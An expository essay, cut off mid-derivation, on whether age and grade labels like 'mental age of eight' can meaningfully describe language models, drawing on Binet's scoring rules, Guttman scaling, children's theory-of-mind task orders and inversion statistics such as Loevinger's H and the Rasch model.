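# Age and grade labels for AI systems: the assumed order of difficulty and where it fails

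## What an age or grade label claims

An age or grade label, such as "a mental age of eight" or "eighth-grade level", is a statement that a test taker performs like the typical person of that age or school grade. Psychologists began giving these labels to children in the early twentieth century, and schools still use them. *Scaling, equating, and linking* (Moses, 2025) lists performance for an age group or grade level as one way a testing program can report scores, along with standards set by content experts and a test taker's standing within a group. More recently, people have applied the labels to AI systems, especially language models.

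In June 2022, for instance, Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, said that if he had not known the company's language model LaMDA was a program, he would have thought it was a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. The age seems to imply that LaMDA can do whatever most eight-year-olds can, such as notice that a shopkeeper has given the wrong change or say what is missing from a drawing of a face. But ordinary eight-year-olds do not know physics, so LaMDA already differs from them in one way, and a reader cannot tell from the age how else it differs.

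Lemoine was giving an impression from conversation. A label based on a test score looks firmer, but it has much the same problem, because the score covers only the questions on the test and readers take the label to cover much more. Whether they are right to do so depends largely on how well performance on some questions predicts performance on others.

### Items, difficulty and cumulative order

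An item is one question or task in a test, marked as passed or failed. Its human difficulty is how hard it is for a defined group of people, and the simplest estimate is the share of the group that fails it. The estimate means little without a named group. *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (Thurstone, 1925) used results that Cyril Burt had collected from 3,000 London schoolchildren. In those results, 39.1% of seven-year-olds answered one question correctly, compared with 68.2% of eight-year-olds.

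Anyone with such figures can rank items from easy to hard. A cumulative order is a ranking with a further property: whoever passes a harder item also passes every easier one. Take four tasks from an early intelligence scale, whose makers placed them at the ages of five, seven, eight and nine. The child counts four coins, counts thirteen coins, counts backward from 20 to 0, and gives change from 20 coins. If the order is cumulative, only these records can occur:

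| Total score | Count 4 coins | Count 13 coins | Count backward | Give change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

If the order is cumulative, a teacher who hears only that a pupil scored 2 knows which two tasks the pupil can do. Without that order, sixteen records are possible, and six of them have a total of 2. In one of these six, the test taker can count backward and give change but cannot count four coins or thirteen. This record contains four inversions, which are pairs of items where the test taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one.

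Test items form a cumulative order if every child who passes a harder item also passes the easier ones. Ranking the items by pass rate doesn't establish this. Suppose that 60 of 100 children pass only item A and the other 40 pass only item B. Item A is easier by pass rate, but no child who passes B also passes A.

### How Binet and Simon turned passes into an age

In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction set up a commission on the schooling of children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The commission decided that no child should go into a special class without an examination, but it did not specify what the examiner should ask. The psychologist Alfred Binet, working with the physician Théodore Simon, proposed thirty short tests of increasing difficulty in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905). In the easiest, the examiner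 moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. The tests had no ages attached, though, as the American psychologist Henry Goddard notes in his introduction to *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), the English translation of the papers.

Binet and Simon added ages to their tests in 1908. They sorted a revised set into groups from three years to thirteen, and put each test at the age where most children passed it. One task was to join two triangles of card into a rectangle. Only a third of four-year-olds managed it, but hardly one in twelve five-year-olds failed, so Binet and Simon put the task at age five.

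Binet and Simon still had to turn each child's passes and failures into a single age, which was difficult because the tests did not form a cumulative order. They wrote that however the tests were arranged, some children would not pass every test up to a point and fail every test after it. Ten nine-year-olds together passed 44 of 50 attempts at the nine-year tests and 36 of 50 at the ten-year tests. Among the moderately difficult tests, different children passed different ones. Binet and Simon suspected that mental faculties develop unevenly and that children's attention wanders, and they concluded that only the sum of many tests could establish a child's level.

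Their 1908 rule starts from the highest age at which the child passes all the tests, with one failure allowed, and adds a year for every five tests passed beyond that level. In their example, a nine-year-old called Jean failed two of the nine-year tests and two of the ten-year tests, so his starting level was eight. He passed three nine-year tests and three ten-year tests, six in all, which added one year and brought him to nine, the same as his actual age.

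Binet simplified the rule in 1911, when he set five tests for nearly every age. The starting point became the age at which the child passed every test, and each test passed above that age added a fifth of a year. His example was an eight-year-old who passed all the six-year tests and then eight more, scattered over the next four years of the scale. That gives 6 + 8/5, or 7.6 years. The table compares this child with an invented one who follows the order of difficulty more closely.

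| Tests for age | Binet's example | A more orderly child |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Seven | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Eight | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Nine | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ten | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Level | 6 + 8/5 = 7.6 | 7 + 3/5 = 7.6 |

Both children have a level of 7.6, but one of them fails most of the seven-year tests and passes a ten-year test. Under the rule, each pass above the starting age adds a fifth of a year, whichever age the test is for, so passing a hard test can make up for failing an easy one. The final figure doesn't show whether this happened.

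The figure also depends on conventions. Under the 1908 rule, Binet's eight-year-old would start at six, gain one year for eight further passes and finish at seven. In 1908 Binet and Simon called their rule arbitrary and warned that a different one could give quite different results. They also moved tests between ages. Repeating seven digits was a twelve-year test in 1908 and a fifteen-year test in 1911, after Binet had found the tests for twelve too hard. According to *The Significance of the Binet Mental Ages*, a 1914 article, average eleven-year-olds reached only about 10.6 on the scale and average twelve-year-olds about 10.9.

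Later writers gave the result its familiar name, mental age: the age whose typical children earn the same result on an age-graded test. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, which gives Binet's eight-year-old 7.6/8, or 0.95. Lewis Terman of Stanford University, whose American version of the test Crump Lab's *Intelligence Testing* dates to 1916, multiplied the quotient by 100 and so produced the intelligence quotient. He also counted credit in months. Where a year of his scale held six tests, each pass earned two months. (A language model has no childhood to divide by, so the quotient is of no use for it and the mental age has to stand alone.)

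### A classification that people read as a measurement

Binet wrote in the 1905 article that the scale gave "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which for practical purposes would serve as well as a measure. He did not think it measured intelligence because, he wrote, intellectual qualities cannot be laid over one another the way a ruler is laid along a surface.

The remark puzzled Terman. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, reports that Terman underlined the phrase about diverse intelligences in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell explains the phrase by contrasting it with length. Lengths differ only in amount, so a metre added to ten metres is the same as a metre added to a hundred. The levels of an attribute can also be ordered when the steps between them differ in kind, which Michell calls a heterogeneous order.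 He suggests that one prison may be more secure than another because of quite different arrangements from those that separate the next two. He admits that he has no direct evidence of which philosophers Binet had in mind, but his reading fits the scale well. A child starts to compare weights and copy a square between the ages of four and five, and to count backward and write from dictation between seven and eight. These two years of progress need not be equal amounts of one thing.

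When the order is heterogeneous, we have to look at the items to tell whether someone at 7.6 has everything that someone at 7 has and a little more. If intelligence were like length, the levels alone would be enough to show this.

### What a grade equivalent leaves out

Schools use a measure similar to mental age called the grade equivalent, which is the school year and month whose typical pupil earns the same score on a given test. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of 3.7, the performance expected of a third grader in the seventh month of the school year. The calculation needs only total scores. Central Rivers AEA (2017), a regional education agency in Iowa, explains that the median raw score of pupils tested in the spring of a grade receives the decimal .8, so the seventh graders' median becomes 7.8 and the eighth graders' becomes 8.8. By construction, half of the seventh graders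 score at or below 7.8, so "grade level" is a median, though parents and newspapers sometimes treat it as a minimum.

Invented numbers show how a fourth grader can arrive at 7.2. Suppose that on a fourth-grade arithmetic test of 40 items the spring median is 30 for sixth graders and 35 for seventh graders. Scores of 30 and 35 then correspond to 6.8 and 7.8, and a score of 32 lies two fifths of the way between them, at 7.2. A fourth grader who passes 32 items receives that grade equivalent. (If the publisher never gave the test to sixth and seventh graders, the 7.2 comes from extending a curve beyond the data.)

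The pupil has done fourth-grade arithmetic about as well as a pupil early in seventh grade would, but she may never have seen a negative number. Central Rivers AEA likewise points out that a fourth grader with a score of 6.3 has not been tested on sixth-grade content or taught any. Even if test items formed a perfect cumulative order, so that passing a hard item implied passing every easier one, passing every fourth-grade item would not show that a pupil could pass the harder seventh-grade items.

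### The weak reading and the strong reading

A label such as "performs like an eight-year-old" therefore has two readings, and much of the trouble comes from sliding between them.

On the weak reading, an age label of eight claims only that the test taker has the same total score on the test as the typical eight-year-old. This can be true of Binet's irregular eight-year-old, of a child who passes the items in order of difficulty, and of a computer program whose pattern of passes and failures resembles neither child's. Checking the claim requires a good sample of eight-year-olds and a fair administration of the test, and the order of the items is irrelevant.

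The strong reading is that the test taker can do what eight-year-olds can do. Most people understand the label this way, and it is the reading that would let someone decide whether to trust a system with a task that an ordinary eight-year-old handles. It depends on the cumulative order, because if a test taker can make up for failed six-year items by passing ten-year items, the total no longer guarantees the six-year abilities. It also depends on abilities outside the test falling into the same order as those inside it, which no scoring rule can ensure.

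Binet rejected the strong reading for some of the people he tested. He wrote in 1905 that a fifteen-year-old with a severe intellectual disability, who is making his first attempts at speech like a child of three, cannot be fully likened to a three-year-old. Some such people had an excellent musical memory, and others had mechanical ability. The 1908 paper describes a smaller discrepancy in a boy of ten and a half, whom Binet and Simon placed at the level of seven. Shown a picture, he merely listed what was in it, as much younger children typically did. But he named a flood, a carriage, a basket, a brush, a pail and a carpet, where a young child names two or three things. So even two children at the same level did not necessarily have the same abilities. Binet and Simon attributed the difference to experience, since the boy had lived longer and picked up more words.

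Research on attitudes produced an exact definition of what the strong reading requires. In 1944 the American social scientist Louis Guttman published a way to test whether a set of questions forms a single scale. Researchers had already used the method to study morale in the United States Army. His definition can be applied to passes and failures by numbering the items from 1 (easiest) to *n* (hardest). The items form a perfect Guttman scale for a group if every member who passes *s* items in total passes items 1 to *s* and fails the rest. The total score then shows exactly which items a test taker passed. Trochim's *Guttman Scaling* gives the example of a ten-item questionnaire on which someone who scores four must have agreed with the first four statements.

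A group's results form a perfect scale exactly when no member has an inversion, meaning a failed item that is easier than one the member passed. Each member must therefore pass the easiest *s* items and fail the rest. This requirement gets stricter quickly as a test grows. Twenty items allow 1,048,576 different records, and a perfect scale permits only 21.

Real answers seldom meet such a standard. According to *Guttman Scale*, an encyclopedia entry, these scales work well for concrete matters such as how much a person smokes, but are harder to build for abstract ones such as attitudes toward marriage. A useful strong label therefore has to rely on an approximate order, and there are statistics for how far a record departs from it. The phrase "for a group" matters more for AI, because a Guttman scale is a joint property of the items and the people who answered them. If eight-year-olds pass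 the items in a cumulative order, the total score is informative about eight-year-olds, but only a language model's own answers can show whether it is also informative about the model.

### Thurstone's objection to mental age

Even the weak reading is ambiguous. Thurstone (1926), in *The Mental Age Concept*, argued that psychologists were using two definitions of mental age without noticing that they give different numbers. Under the customary definition, a child's mental age is the age at which the child's score is the average. Under the other, it is the average age of everybody who earned that score. The two would agree only if age and score were perfectly correlated, which Thurstone regarded as impossible.

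The size of the gap depends on $r$, the correlation between age and score. Assume straight-line relations, and let $m$ be the mean age of the children tested, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their ages, and $z$ the child's score in standard deviations from the mean. Children of age $x$ have an average score of $r(x-m)/\sigma$. Setting that equal to $z$ and solving for $x$ gives the customary mental age, $m + \sigma z/r$. The average age of children who score $z$ is $m + r\sigma z$, which is only $r^2$ times as far from $m$ as the customary mental age.

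If a group of children has a mean age of eight and their test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with age, a child whose score equals the ten-year-old average has a mental age of 10 by the customary definition. The average age of the children who earn that score is 8 + 0.8² × 2, or about 9.3. Both figures are correct, but the second depends on the sample, because including more older children raises the average age at every score.

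The customary definition of mental age doesn't work for adults. Thurstone considered a test on which average scores stop rising at sixteen. The average sixteen-year-old and the average forty-year-old then earn the same score, so by that definition the score has mental ages of 16, 40 and everything in between. Always taking the lowest of these ages would give a single answer, but Thurstone saw little reason to express the score as an age at all. Averaging the ages of the people who earn the score does no better, because the result depends on how many people of each age the tester included.

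His remedy was to report a person's percentile within a named group. A child might be at the 70th percentile of eight-year-olds and the 50th percentile of ten-year-olds. Percentiles work at any age, allow comparison with older children, and make it clear that one total score is being compared with other people's totals. They still do not show which items the person passed. A test taker at the 50th percentile of eight-year-olds may have passed items that few eight-year-olds pass and failed items that nearly all of them pass.

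## Getting the order from children, and how far they follow it

To rank items by difficulty, a researcher picks a group of people, called the norm group, gives them all the same items and orders the items by the share of the group that passes each one. For an age label, the researcher also checks that older children pass each item more often than younger children do. An item that fails this check may still be hard, but passing it is not evidence that a child is older.

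Choosing the norm group comes first because the order of difficulty depends on who was tested. For another group, the same items may fall in a different order of difficulty or become solvable at different ages.

### A worked example: six tasks about other minds

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the everyday ability to explain what people do by what they want, believe and feel. In 2004 Wellman and Liu published a scale of five short tasks that measure it in preschoolers. Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter (2012), in *The Mind Behind the Message*, added a sixth task for older children. From easiest to hardest, the six ideas are:

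- **Diverse desires**: two people can want different things.
- **Diverse beliefs**: two people can believe different things about the same situation, and either might be right.
- **Knowledge access**: someone who has not seen a thing does not know about it.
- **False belief**: someone who sees a misleading container will be wrong about what is in it.
- **Hidden emotion**: a person can feel one emotion and show another.
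- **Sarcasm**: a girl says "It's a lovely day for a picnic" as rain soaks the food, and the child has to explain why she said it.

The norm group was 68 typically developing Australian children aged three to eleven, from schools in mostly middle-class areas. Peterson and her co-authors left out any child with a known or suspected disability. They used six different task orders, so that tiredness or practice would not always affect the same task, although every session began with one of the three easiest. These are the pass rates:

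| Task | Aged 3–5 (23 children) | Aged 6–7.5 (16) | Aged 7.5–11.5 (29) | All 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | 96% | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| Diverse beliefs | 83% | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| Knowledge access | 74% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| False belief | 43% | 69% | 100% | 74% |
| Hidden emotion | 22% | 50% | 79% | 53% |
| Sarcasm | 4% | 50% | 41% | 31% |

The last column gives the order. False belief and hidden emotion pass the age check easily, but sarcasm fits less well, because its pass rate falls from 50% in the middle group to 41% in the oldest. The middle group has only 16 children, so one child changes its pass rate by about six percentage points, and the nine-point drop could easily be chance. A tester would still need data from more seven- and nine-year-olds to use sarcasm to tell the two ages apart.

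The first three tasks had nearly the same number of passes, with 65, 63 and 62 out of 68 children. Almost every child over six passed all three, so the order of the tasks depends mainly on the 23 youngest children, of whom 22, 19 and 17 passed, respectively. A norm group has to include people who still fail the easy items, because otherwise those items can't be ranked by difficulty.

An item's difficulty also depends on how it is scored. In the original hidden-emotion task, a child could pass by pointing at a "neutral" face to show how a boy was trying to look. Because many people in a separate sample of children and adults called that face angry, Peterson and colleagues added a question about why the boy wanted to look that way. A child who could point but not explain might pass the old version and fail the new one, so the item would be harder even though the pictures and story were the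 same.

Two groups of children may acquire abilities in the same order but at different ages. *Developing an Understanding of Mind*, a doctoral thesis on theory of mind across cultures, cites comparisons of Italy with Britain, Hong Kong with mainland China, and Japan with Korea in which the age of understanding false belief differed by up to two years. It also cites a study of five cultures, including India, Canada and Peru, that found much the same age in all of them. If the two-year difference is right, the same performance on this task could be labelled "four years old" against one norm group and "six" against another.

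### Why children share an order at all

Nothing in the ranking procedure makes individual children follow the result. They do so, roughly, for four reasons.

Some items include easier ones as steps. A child who counts thirteen coins has to count four of them on the way, so apart from slips of attention, anyone who can pass the harder task can also do the easier one. This depends on how the test taker gets the answer. Giving change involves subtraction if the child works the answer out, but a child who has memorised the change for one particular coin may pass without being able to subtract.

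Children's bodies and brains also mature on a similar schedule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that adults have a distinctive brain network for thinking about minds, which is not apparent in infants and emerges over childhood in step with children's understanding. A learner that doesn't grow as humans do could acquire the same abilities without this maturation.

Teaching also affects the order. Schools introduce counting before fractions and fractions before algebra, partly because the later topics use the earlier ones and partly by convention. Much teaching also happens in conversation at home, and children's progress depends heavily on it. Deaf children whose parents are deaf and sign to them from birth move through the theory-of-mind tasks as fast as hearing children, but those with hearing parents, who typically learn to sign later, are years behind. Maturation alone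 would not produce this gap, since both groups are deaf.

Children who are ahead on one task tend to be ahead on others. In the Australian norm group, the number of tasks passed had a correlation of 0.64 with age and 0.65 with a score for understanding grammar. Because of this tendency, fewer children fail an easier task but pass a harder one, though it does not determine which task is harder. For example, 18 of the 68 children failed the false belief task, and 36 passed the harder hidden emotion task. If the results on the two tasks were independent, we would expect about 18 × 36/68, or between nine and ten children, to fail the first and pass the second, but only one did.

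Of the four reasons, only containment makes the order necessary, and only for test takers who actually go through the contained step. The other three describe how children grow up and may not hold for a machine.

### How many children fit

In the Australian norm group, 59 of the 68 children (87%) fitted the six-step order exactly. The reproducibility coefficient, a measure of how well total scores predict individual answers, was 0.98.

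Those figures slightly overstate how well the scale fits. About 18 children passed all six tasks, and a child who passes everything fits any order. Without them, 41 of the remaining 50 fit, or 82%. For a similar reason, Peterson and colleagues dropped the two easiest tasks, which nearly everyone passed, and found that 65 of 68 children fitted the order of the other four. So six of the nine children who broke the full order did so only in pairs of tasks that included one of the two easiest. Some of these may have been slips, because a child also failed a task by getting a control question wrong, such as one that checked whether the child had followed the story. Even if none were slips, 82% is far above what chance would give. For example, there are six ways to pass five tasks out of six, and only one of them fits the order.

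Children would probably follow an order less closely on an ordinary test, because the tasks on this scale were chosen to form one. Their wording, format and length were kept as similar as possible, so that they differed mainly in the idea the child had to understand. Peterson and her co-authors looked for a sixth task that would keep the set "strictly scalable". An ordinary arithmetic exam may have an easy sum inside a long paragraph and a hard one in a single line, and a weak reader who is good at sums will produce inversions.

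*Socialization, Logical Reasoning, and Concept Development in the Child*, an older study of how children understand money, covers three sets of questions, on naming coins, on which money is worth more and on making change. Each set formed a scale among both business-class and working-class children, and a child's rank in the group predicted the child's answers with at least 90% accuracy. The order held in both social classes, which is some evidence that it was not specific to one kind of home. However, each set was scaled separately, so we cannot tell from the result whether a child who is good at naming coins is equally far along in making change.

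Children have followed a sequence less closely when it came from a theory. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children learn to classify things in a fixed order of steps. In one of his tasks, a child looks at some flowers, part of them primulas, and says whether a bunch of all the primulas or a bunch of all the flowers would be bigger. Young children often answer that the two are the same, because they compare the primulas with the other flowers and forget that primulas are flowers too. Researchers have replicated that mistake many times, which shows that the task is hard for young children but not that the steps come in the order Piaget described. When Kofsky tested a predicted sequence of classification tasks in 1966, the children followed it only in part.

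Broad intelligence tests produce even more scatter, as Binet and Simon found with their nine-year-olds. Their scale included digits, drawings, coins and definitions, and children differ in which of these they practise and enjoy. The tests for neighbouring ages were also close in difficulty, so a small difference could reverse the order of two tests.

### Groups with a different order

The best-known exception to the theory-of-mind order comes from China. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (Wellman and colleagues, 2006) compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia, and reported a common sequence of understanding along with differences between the cultures. The order of the second and third tasks differs. Children in the West generally grasp that people can have different beliefs before they grasp that someone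 who has not looked does not know. Children in China, Japan and Singapore grasp these in the reverse order, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

Its explanation is that Chinese tradition values the common knowledge that every right-minded person should acquire, while Americans put more weight on each person's right to an opinion. Chinese parents accordingly talk to their children more about knowing, and American parents more about thinking. An explanation like this is easy to find once the result is known, but a later successful prediction gives it some support. Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011), in *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development*, tested 58 Iranian and 77 Australian children aged three to six, and correctly predicted that the Iranian children would follow the order seen in China. The two groups did not differ in their overall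 rate of progress, so comparing total scores would not have revealed the reversal.

The reversal is also small. Of the ten possible pairs among the five tasks, only one changes order, and those two tasks were almost equally hard for the Australian norm group, with 63 passes on one and 62 on the other. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children*, a Swedish study, found no difference between these two tasks, although the children otherwise followed the usual progression.

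The swap makes only a total of two ambiguous, because the second task passed is diverse beliefs in one country and knowledge access in the other. Under either order, a child who passes one task has passed diverse desires, and a child who passes three has passed diverse desires, diverse beliefs and knowledge access. The tasks passed for totals of four and five are also the same. On any scale, swapping two neighbouring items changes the meaning of exactly one total.

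Other parts of the order seem to hold across languages and cultures. *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study* describes evidence from children's own talk that two- and three-year-olds often mention wanting and needing but rarely thinking or knowing. Verbs for beliefs become common at about four or five. This pattern appears in American, Chinese and Spanish-speaking children and in deaf children who sign, so it does not depend on the wording of a particular test. Results on emotion are similar but a little less regular. In *The Understanding of Emotion among Young Chinese Children*, Tang, Harris and colleagues report that Chinese preschoolers followed the same general trend as children in Western Europe, but were better at telling real from apparent emotion and worse at seeing that a reminder can bring a feeling back.

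### Late in the usual order, or in another order

Peterson and her co-authors also tested 31 deaf children of hearing parents and 44 autistic children. Both groups had an average age between nine and ten. The results show that an age label can be right about a delayed child in some ways and wrong in others. The table compares both groups with the youngest typically developing children, whose average age was 4.75 years.

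| Task | Typical, aged 3–5 | Deaf, aged 6–12 | Autistic, aged 5–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Diverse beliefs | 83% | 94% | 86% |
| Knowledge access | 74% | 64% | 70% |
| False belief | 43% | 52% | 43% |
| Hidden emotion | 22% | 19% | 52% |
| Sarcasm | 4% | 3% | 23% |
| Average tasks passed | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The deaf children look much like the preschoolers on every line, and 29 of the 31 fitted the usual order exactly. One could fairly say that these children understood minds about as well as typical four- or five-year-olds, both in total score and on the separate tasks. This comparison does not cover their arithmetic or their knowledge of the world, which they had had five more years to learn.

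The autistic children passed the false-belief task exactly as often as the preschoolers, but more than twice as many of them passed hidden emotion. An age label based on false belief would therefore underestimate what they knew about hidden feelings. Their total scores would not reveal the problem either, because their average did not differ reliably from the deaf children's after the researchers adjusted for age and language.

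Peterson and colleagues had predicted that autistic children would follow an order of their own, with hidden emotion before false belief, because an earlier study had found that order in different children. Of the 44 autistic children, 35 (80%) fitted it exactly. Nine autistic children passed hidden emotion and failed false belief, compared with one typically developing child and none of the deaf children, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The pass counts imply that another five autistic children passed false belief and failed hidden emotion, and a split of nine to five could easily be chance. The evidence is therefore strong that the usual order fails for many autistic children, but weaker that one alternative order fits them all. In a group of 41 children with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis, 26 passed hidden emotion and 26 passed false belief.

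### When one child's abilities are far apart

Piaget found that children learn to apply a single principle to different properties at different ages. A child who watches someone roll a ball of clay into a sausage may insist that there is still as much clay, but deny that it weighs the same. Children typically accept that the weight is unchanged a couple of years later, and that the volume is unchanged later again. The three tasks still form a perfect cumulative scale if every child masters them in that order. But a label can't just name the principle, because "understands that quantities stay the same" can be true of a child for amount and false for weight, and the child has to be tested on each property to find out.

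Piaget expected several kinds of reasoning to appear at about the same time because he thought they shared an underlying structure. They included knowing that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes, arranging objects by size, and inferring that A is longer than C from knowing that A is longer than B and B is longer than C. Later studies found that these abilities appear at different times, even when they all concern a single property such as length, and that their order differs from study to study. This was a harder problem for his theory. Details of the tasks may explain some of the variation, but whatever the cause, passing one task is weak evidence that a child will pass the others.

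The largest gaps occur in people with isolated exceptional skills, which psychologists call savant skills. Someone may be able to name the weekday of almost any date within seconds and still need help with everyday tasks that most young children manage. Many, but not all, people with these skills are autistic. Averaging the two levels would give an age that overstates the person's everyday abilities and understates their exceptional skill.

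### How much disorder a child's label can tolerate

A label compares a child with typical children, who do not always follow the order. In the Australian norm group, 9 of the 68 children broke the order of six well-chosen tasks. It would be unreasonable to withhold a label from a child for once passing a harder item and failing an easier one, if children in the norm group do the same, particularly when the two items are nearly equal in difficulty. The Chinese and Iranian results show that even when two neighbouring tasks consistently swap places, most total scores keep the same meaning.

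Failures far below the child's level are another matter. All 29 of the oldest Australian children passed each of the first four tasks, while 79% passed hidden emotion and 41% passed sarcasm. If we say that a child understands minds like a typical eight- or nine-year-old, we imply that the child will pass the first four. We imply rather little about sarcasm, which most children of that age failed. A child who explained the sarcastic remark but failed knowledge access could still reach a total of five, close to the oldest group's average of 5.2, and the label would then be wrong about something that nearly every child of that age can do. ("Nearly" is necessary, because with only 29 children tested, a true failure rate of up to about one in ten would be compatible with no failures.)

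Whether an age label is still usable therefore depends on how far apart the out-of-order items are, as well as on how many there are. If a deaf child passes the items on the theory-of-mind scale late but in the usual order, an age is a usable summary of the child's results on that scale. For an autistic child who passes hidden emotion and fails false belief, it is better to report the two results separately. On a broad test like Binet's, even ordinary children commonly have passes and failures scattered over several years. The age summarises the total, and a particular skill, such as giving change, has to be tested directly.

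## Checking whether a test taker follows the order

After ranking items by children's pass rates, researchers can give the same items to another test taker and see how closely the results follow that ranking. Suppose a child and a language model each answer ten items, numbered from 1 (easiest for children) to 10 (hardest). In the table, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
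|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The child and the model have the same total score, so any label based on the total would be the same for both. But the child passes the five easiest items and fails the three hardest, while the model fails the easiest item and passes the two hardest.

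### Counting inversions

The simplest check is to count inversions. The child has one, having failed item 6 but passed item 7. The model failed item 1, which is easier than all six items it passed; items 3 and 4, which are each easier than five of them; and item 8, which is easier than two. That makes 6 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 18 inversions.

Only a pair of items with one pass and one failure can be an inversion. A test taker who passes $r$ of $n$ items has $r(n-r)$ such pairs, so one who passes 6 of 10 can have at most 6 × 4 = 24 inversions, which happens when the four failures are the four easiest items. The child has 1/24 of the possible inversions, or 0.04, and the model has 18/24, or 0.75. We divide by the maximum because it changes with the total number of passes. It is only 9 for someone who passes nine items out of ten, and it is zero for a perfect score, which gives no evidence about order.

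If the six passes fell on the ten items at random, the passed item would be the harder one in half of the 24 pairs on average, a share of 0.5. The model's share of 0.75 might suggest that it does better on items children find hard than on items they find easy, but ten items are too few to show this. Of the 210 ways to place six passes among ten items, 27 (13%) have at least as many inversions as the model's 18. Only two have one inversion or none, so the child's record would rarely occur if passes fell at random. On a test of 100 items with 60 passes, a share of 0.75 would be strong evidence of a reversed order.

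Each inversion adds one to the count, however far apart the two items are. Failing item 1 and passing item 10 counts the same as failing item 6 and passing item 7, although it is much more surprising.

### Reproducibility and H

Guttman's own measure was the coefficient of reproducibility, which is the share of a group's answers that the scale predicts correctly:

$$\text{reproducibility} = 1 - \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

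By convention, a scale is acceptable if its reproducibility is 0.90 or more. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) describes two ways to count the errors. Some statistical programs predict the answers from the total. Because the child's total is 6, they predict passes on items 1 to 6 and failures on the rest, so the answers to items 6 and 7 are both errors. Guttman instead arranged the table to minimize the errors. If we predict that the child passes items 1 to 5 and fails the rest, the only error is the pass on item 7. The child's record alone would have a reproducibility of 0.8 by the first method and 0.9 by the second.

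How errors are counted also affects published figures. The 68 Australian children who took the six theory-of-mind tasks gave 408 answers, and nine of the children broke the order. Counting one error for each of these nine gives a reproducibility of 0.978, and counting two gives 0.956. The reported 0.98 matches the more lenient count.

Very easy and very hard items inflate the coefficient of reproducibility because they are easy to predict for everyone. Suppose that 95% of a group passes each of five items and 5% passes each of five others, and that the items are otherwise unrelated. Predicting that everybody passes the first five and fails the last five is right 95% of the time. The coefficient is then at least 0.95, although knowing whether a person passed one item doesn't help predict whether they passed another. Kenny (1977), in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, therefore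 proposed comparing the coefficient with a chance level. One version of the chance level treats the items as independent, and the other also accounts for how many items each person passed.

Loevinger's H has such a baseline built in:

$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{observed inversions}}{\text{inversions expected if the items were unrelated}}$$

For one pair of items, the expected number of inversions is the number of people who fail the easier item multiplied by the share who pass the harder one. For false belief and hidden emotion in the Australian group, that gives about 9.5. There was one observed inversion, so H for this pair is 1 − 1/9.5, or about 0.90. For a whole test, we add up the observed and the expected inversions over all pairs before dividing. H is 1 if there are no inversions and 0 if there are as many as unrelated items would produce. Rob Mokken, who built a method of scale analysis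 on H in 1971, called a scale weak from 0.3, medium from 0.4 and strong from 0.5. He did not regard items with an H below 0.3 as a scale.

These cut-offs are rules of thumb. Linacre simulated answers from people who followed a single order of difficulty apart from chance, and found that H still depended on how much the items varied in difficulty and the people in ability. He concluded that neither reproducibility nor H is much use for judging data quality. That seems too harsh for H, which at least separates related items from unrelated ones, but his simulations are a good reason not to compare H values from very different groups. A set of AI models ranging from tiny ones to the largest could have a high H largely because the models differ so much in overall ability.

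A more serious problem for age labels is that researchers normally calculate H with the items in the tested group's own order of difficulty. A high value then shows that the group's members share an order, but it may not be the typical children's order. For the 44 autistic children in the Australian study, H for false belief and hidden emotion is 0.45 if we take hidden emotion as the easier task, as it was for them, but 0.31 if we take false belief as the easier, as it was for the typical children. To find out whether a set of models follows the typical children's order, we have to fix that order first and then count the models' inversions against it.

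Reproducibility and H also describe groups. To label one model, we need to know whether its own record is unusual, which requires knowing how many inversions an ordinary test taker would produce by chance.

### How many inversions chance allows

In a Guttman scale, a test taker always passes an item below their level and always fails one above it. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch replaced this in the 1950s with a probability. He, Rubinstein and colleagues (2016), in *TopicResponse*, accordingly call the Rasch model a stochastic counterpart to the Guttman scale. If $\theta$ is the test taker's ability and $\delta$ is the difficulty of the item, the chance of a pass is

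$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

In the Rasch model, ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The chance is 88% if their ability is two logits above the item's difficulty and 12% if it is two logits below. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003) places Mokken's method between Guttman's and Rasch's. Mokken's method assumes only that people with more ability are more likely to pass each item, while the Rasch model also specifies how much more likely.

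That extra assumption produces a useful formula for inversions. Take an easy item and a hard one that is $d$ logits harder. The odds of passing an item, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, are $e^{\theta-\delta}$. Dividing the chance of passing only the hard item by the chance of passing only the easy one therefore gives

$$\frac{e^{\theta-\delta_{\text{hard}}}}{e^{\theta-\delta_{\text{easy}}}} = e^{-d}$$

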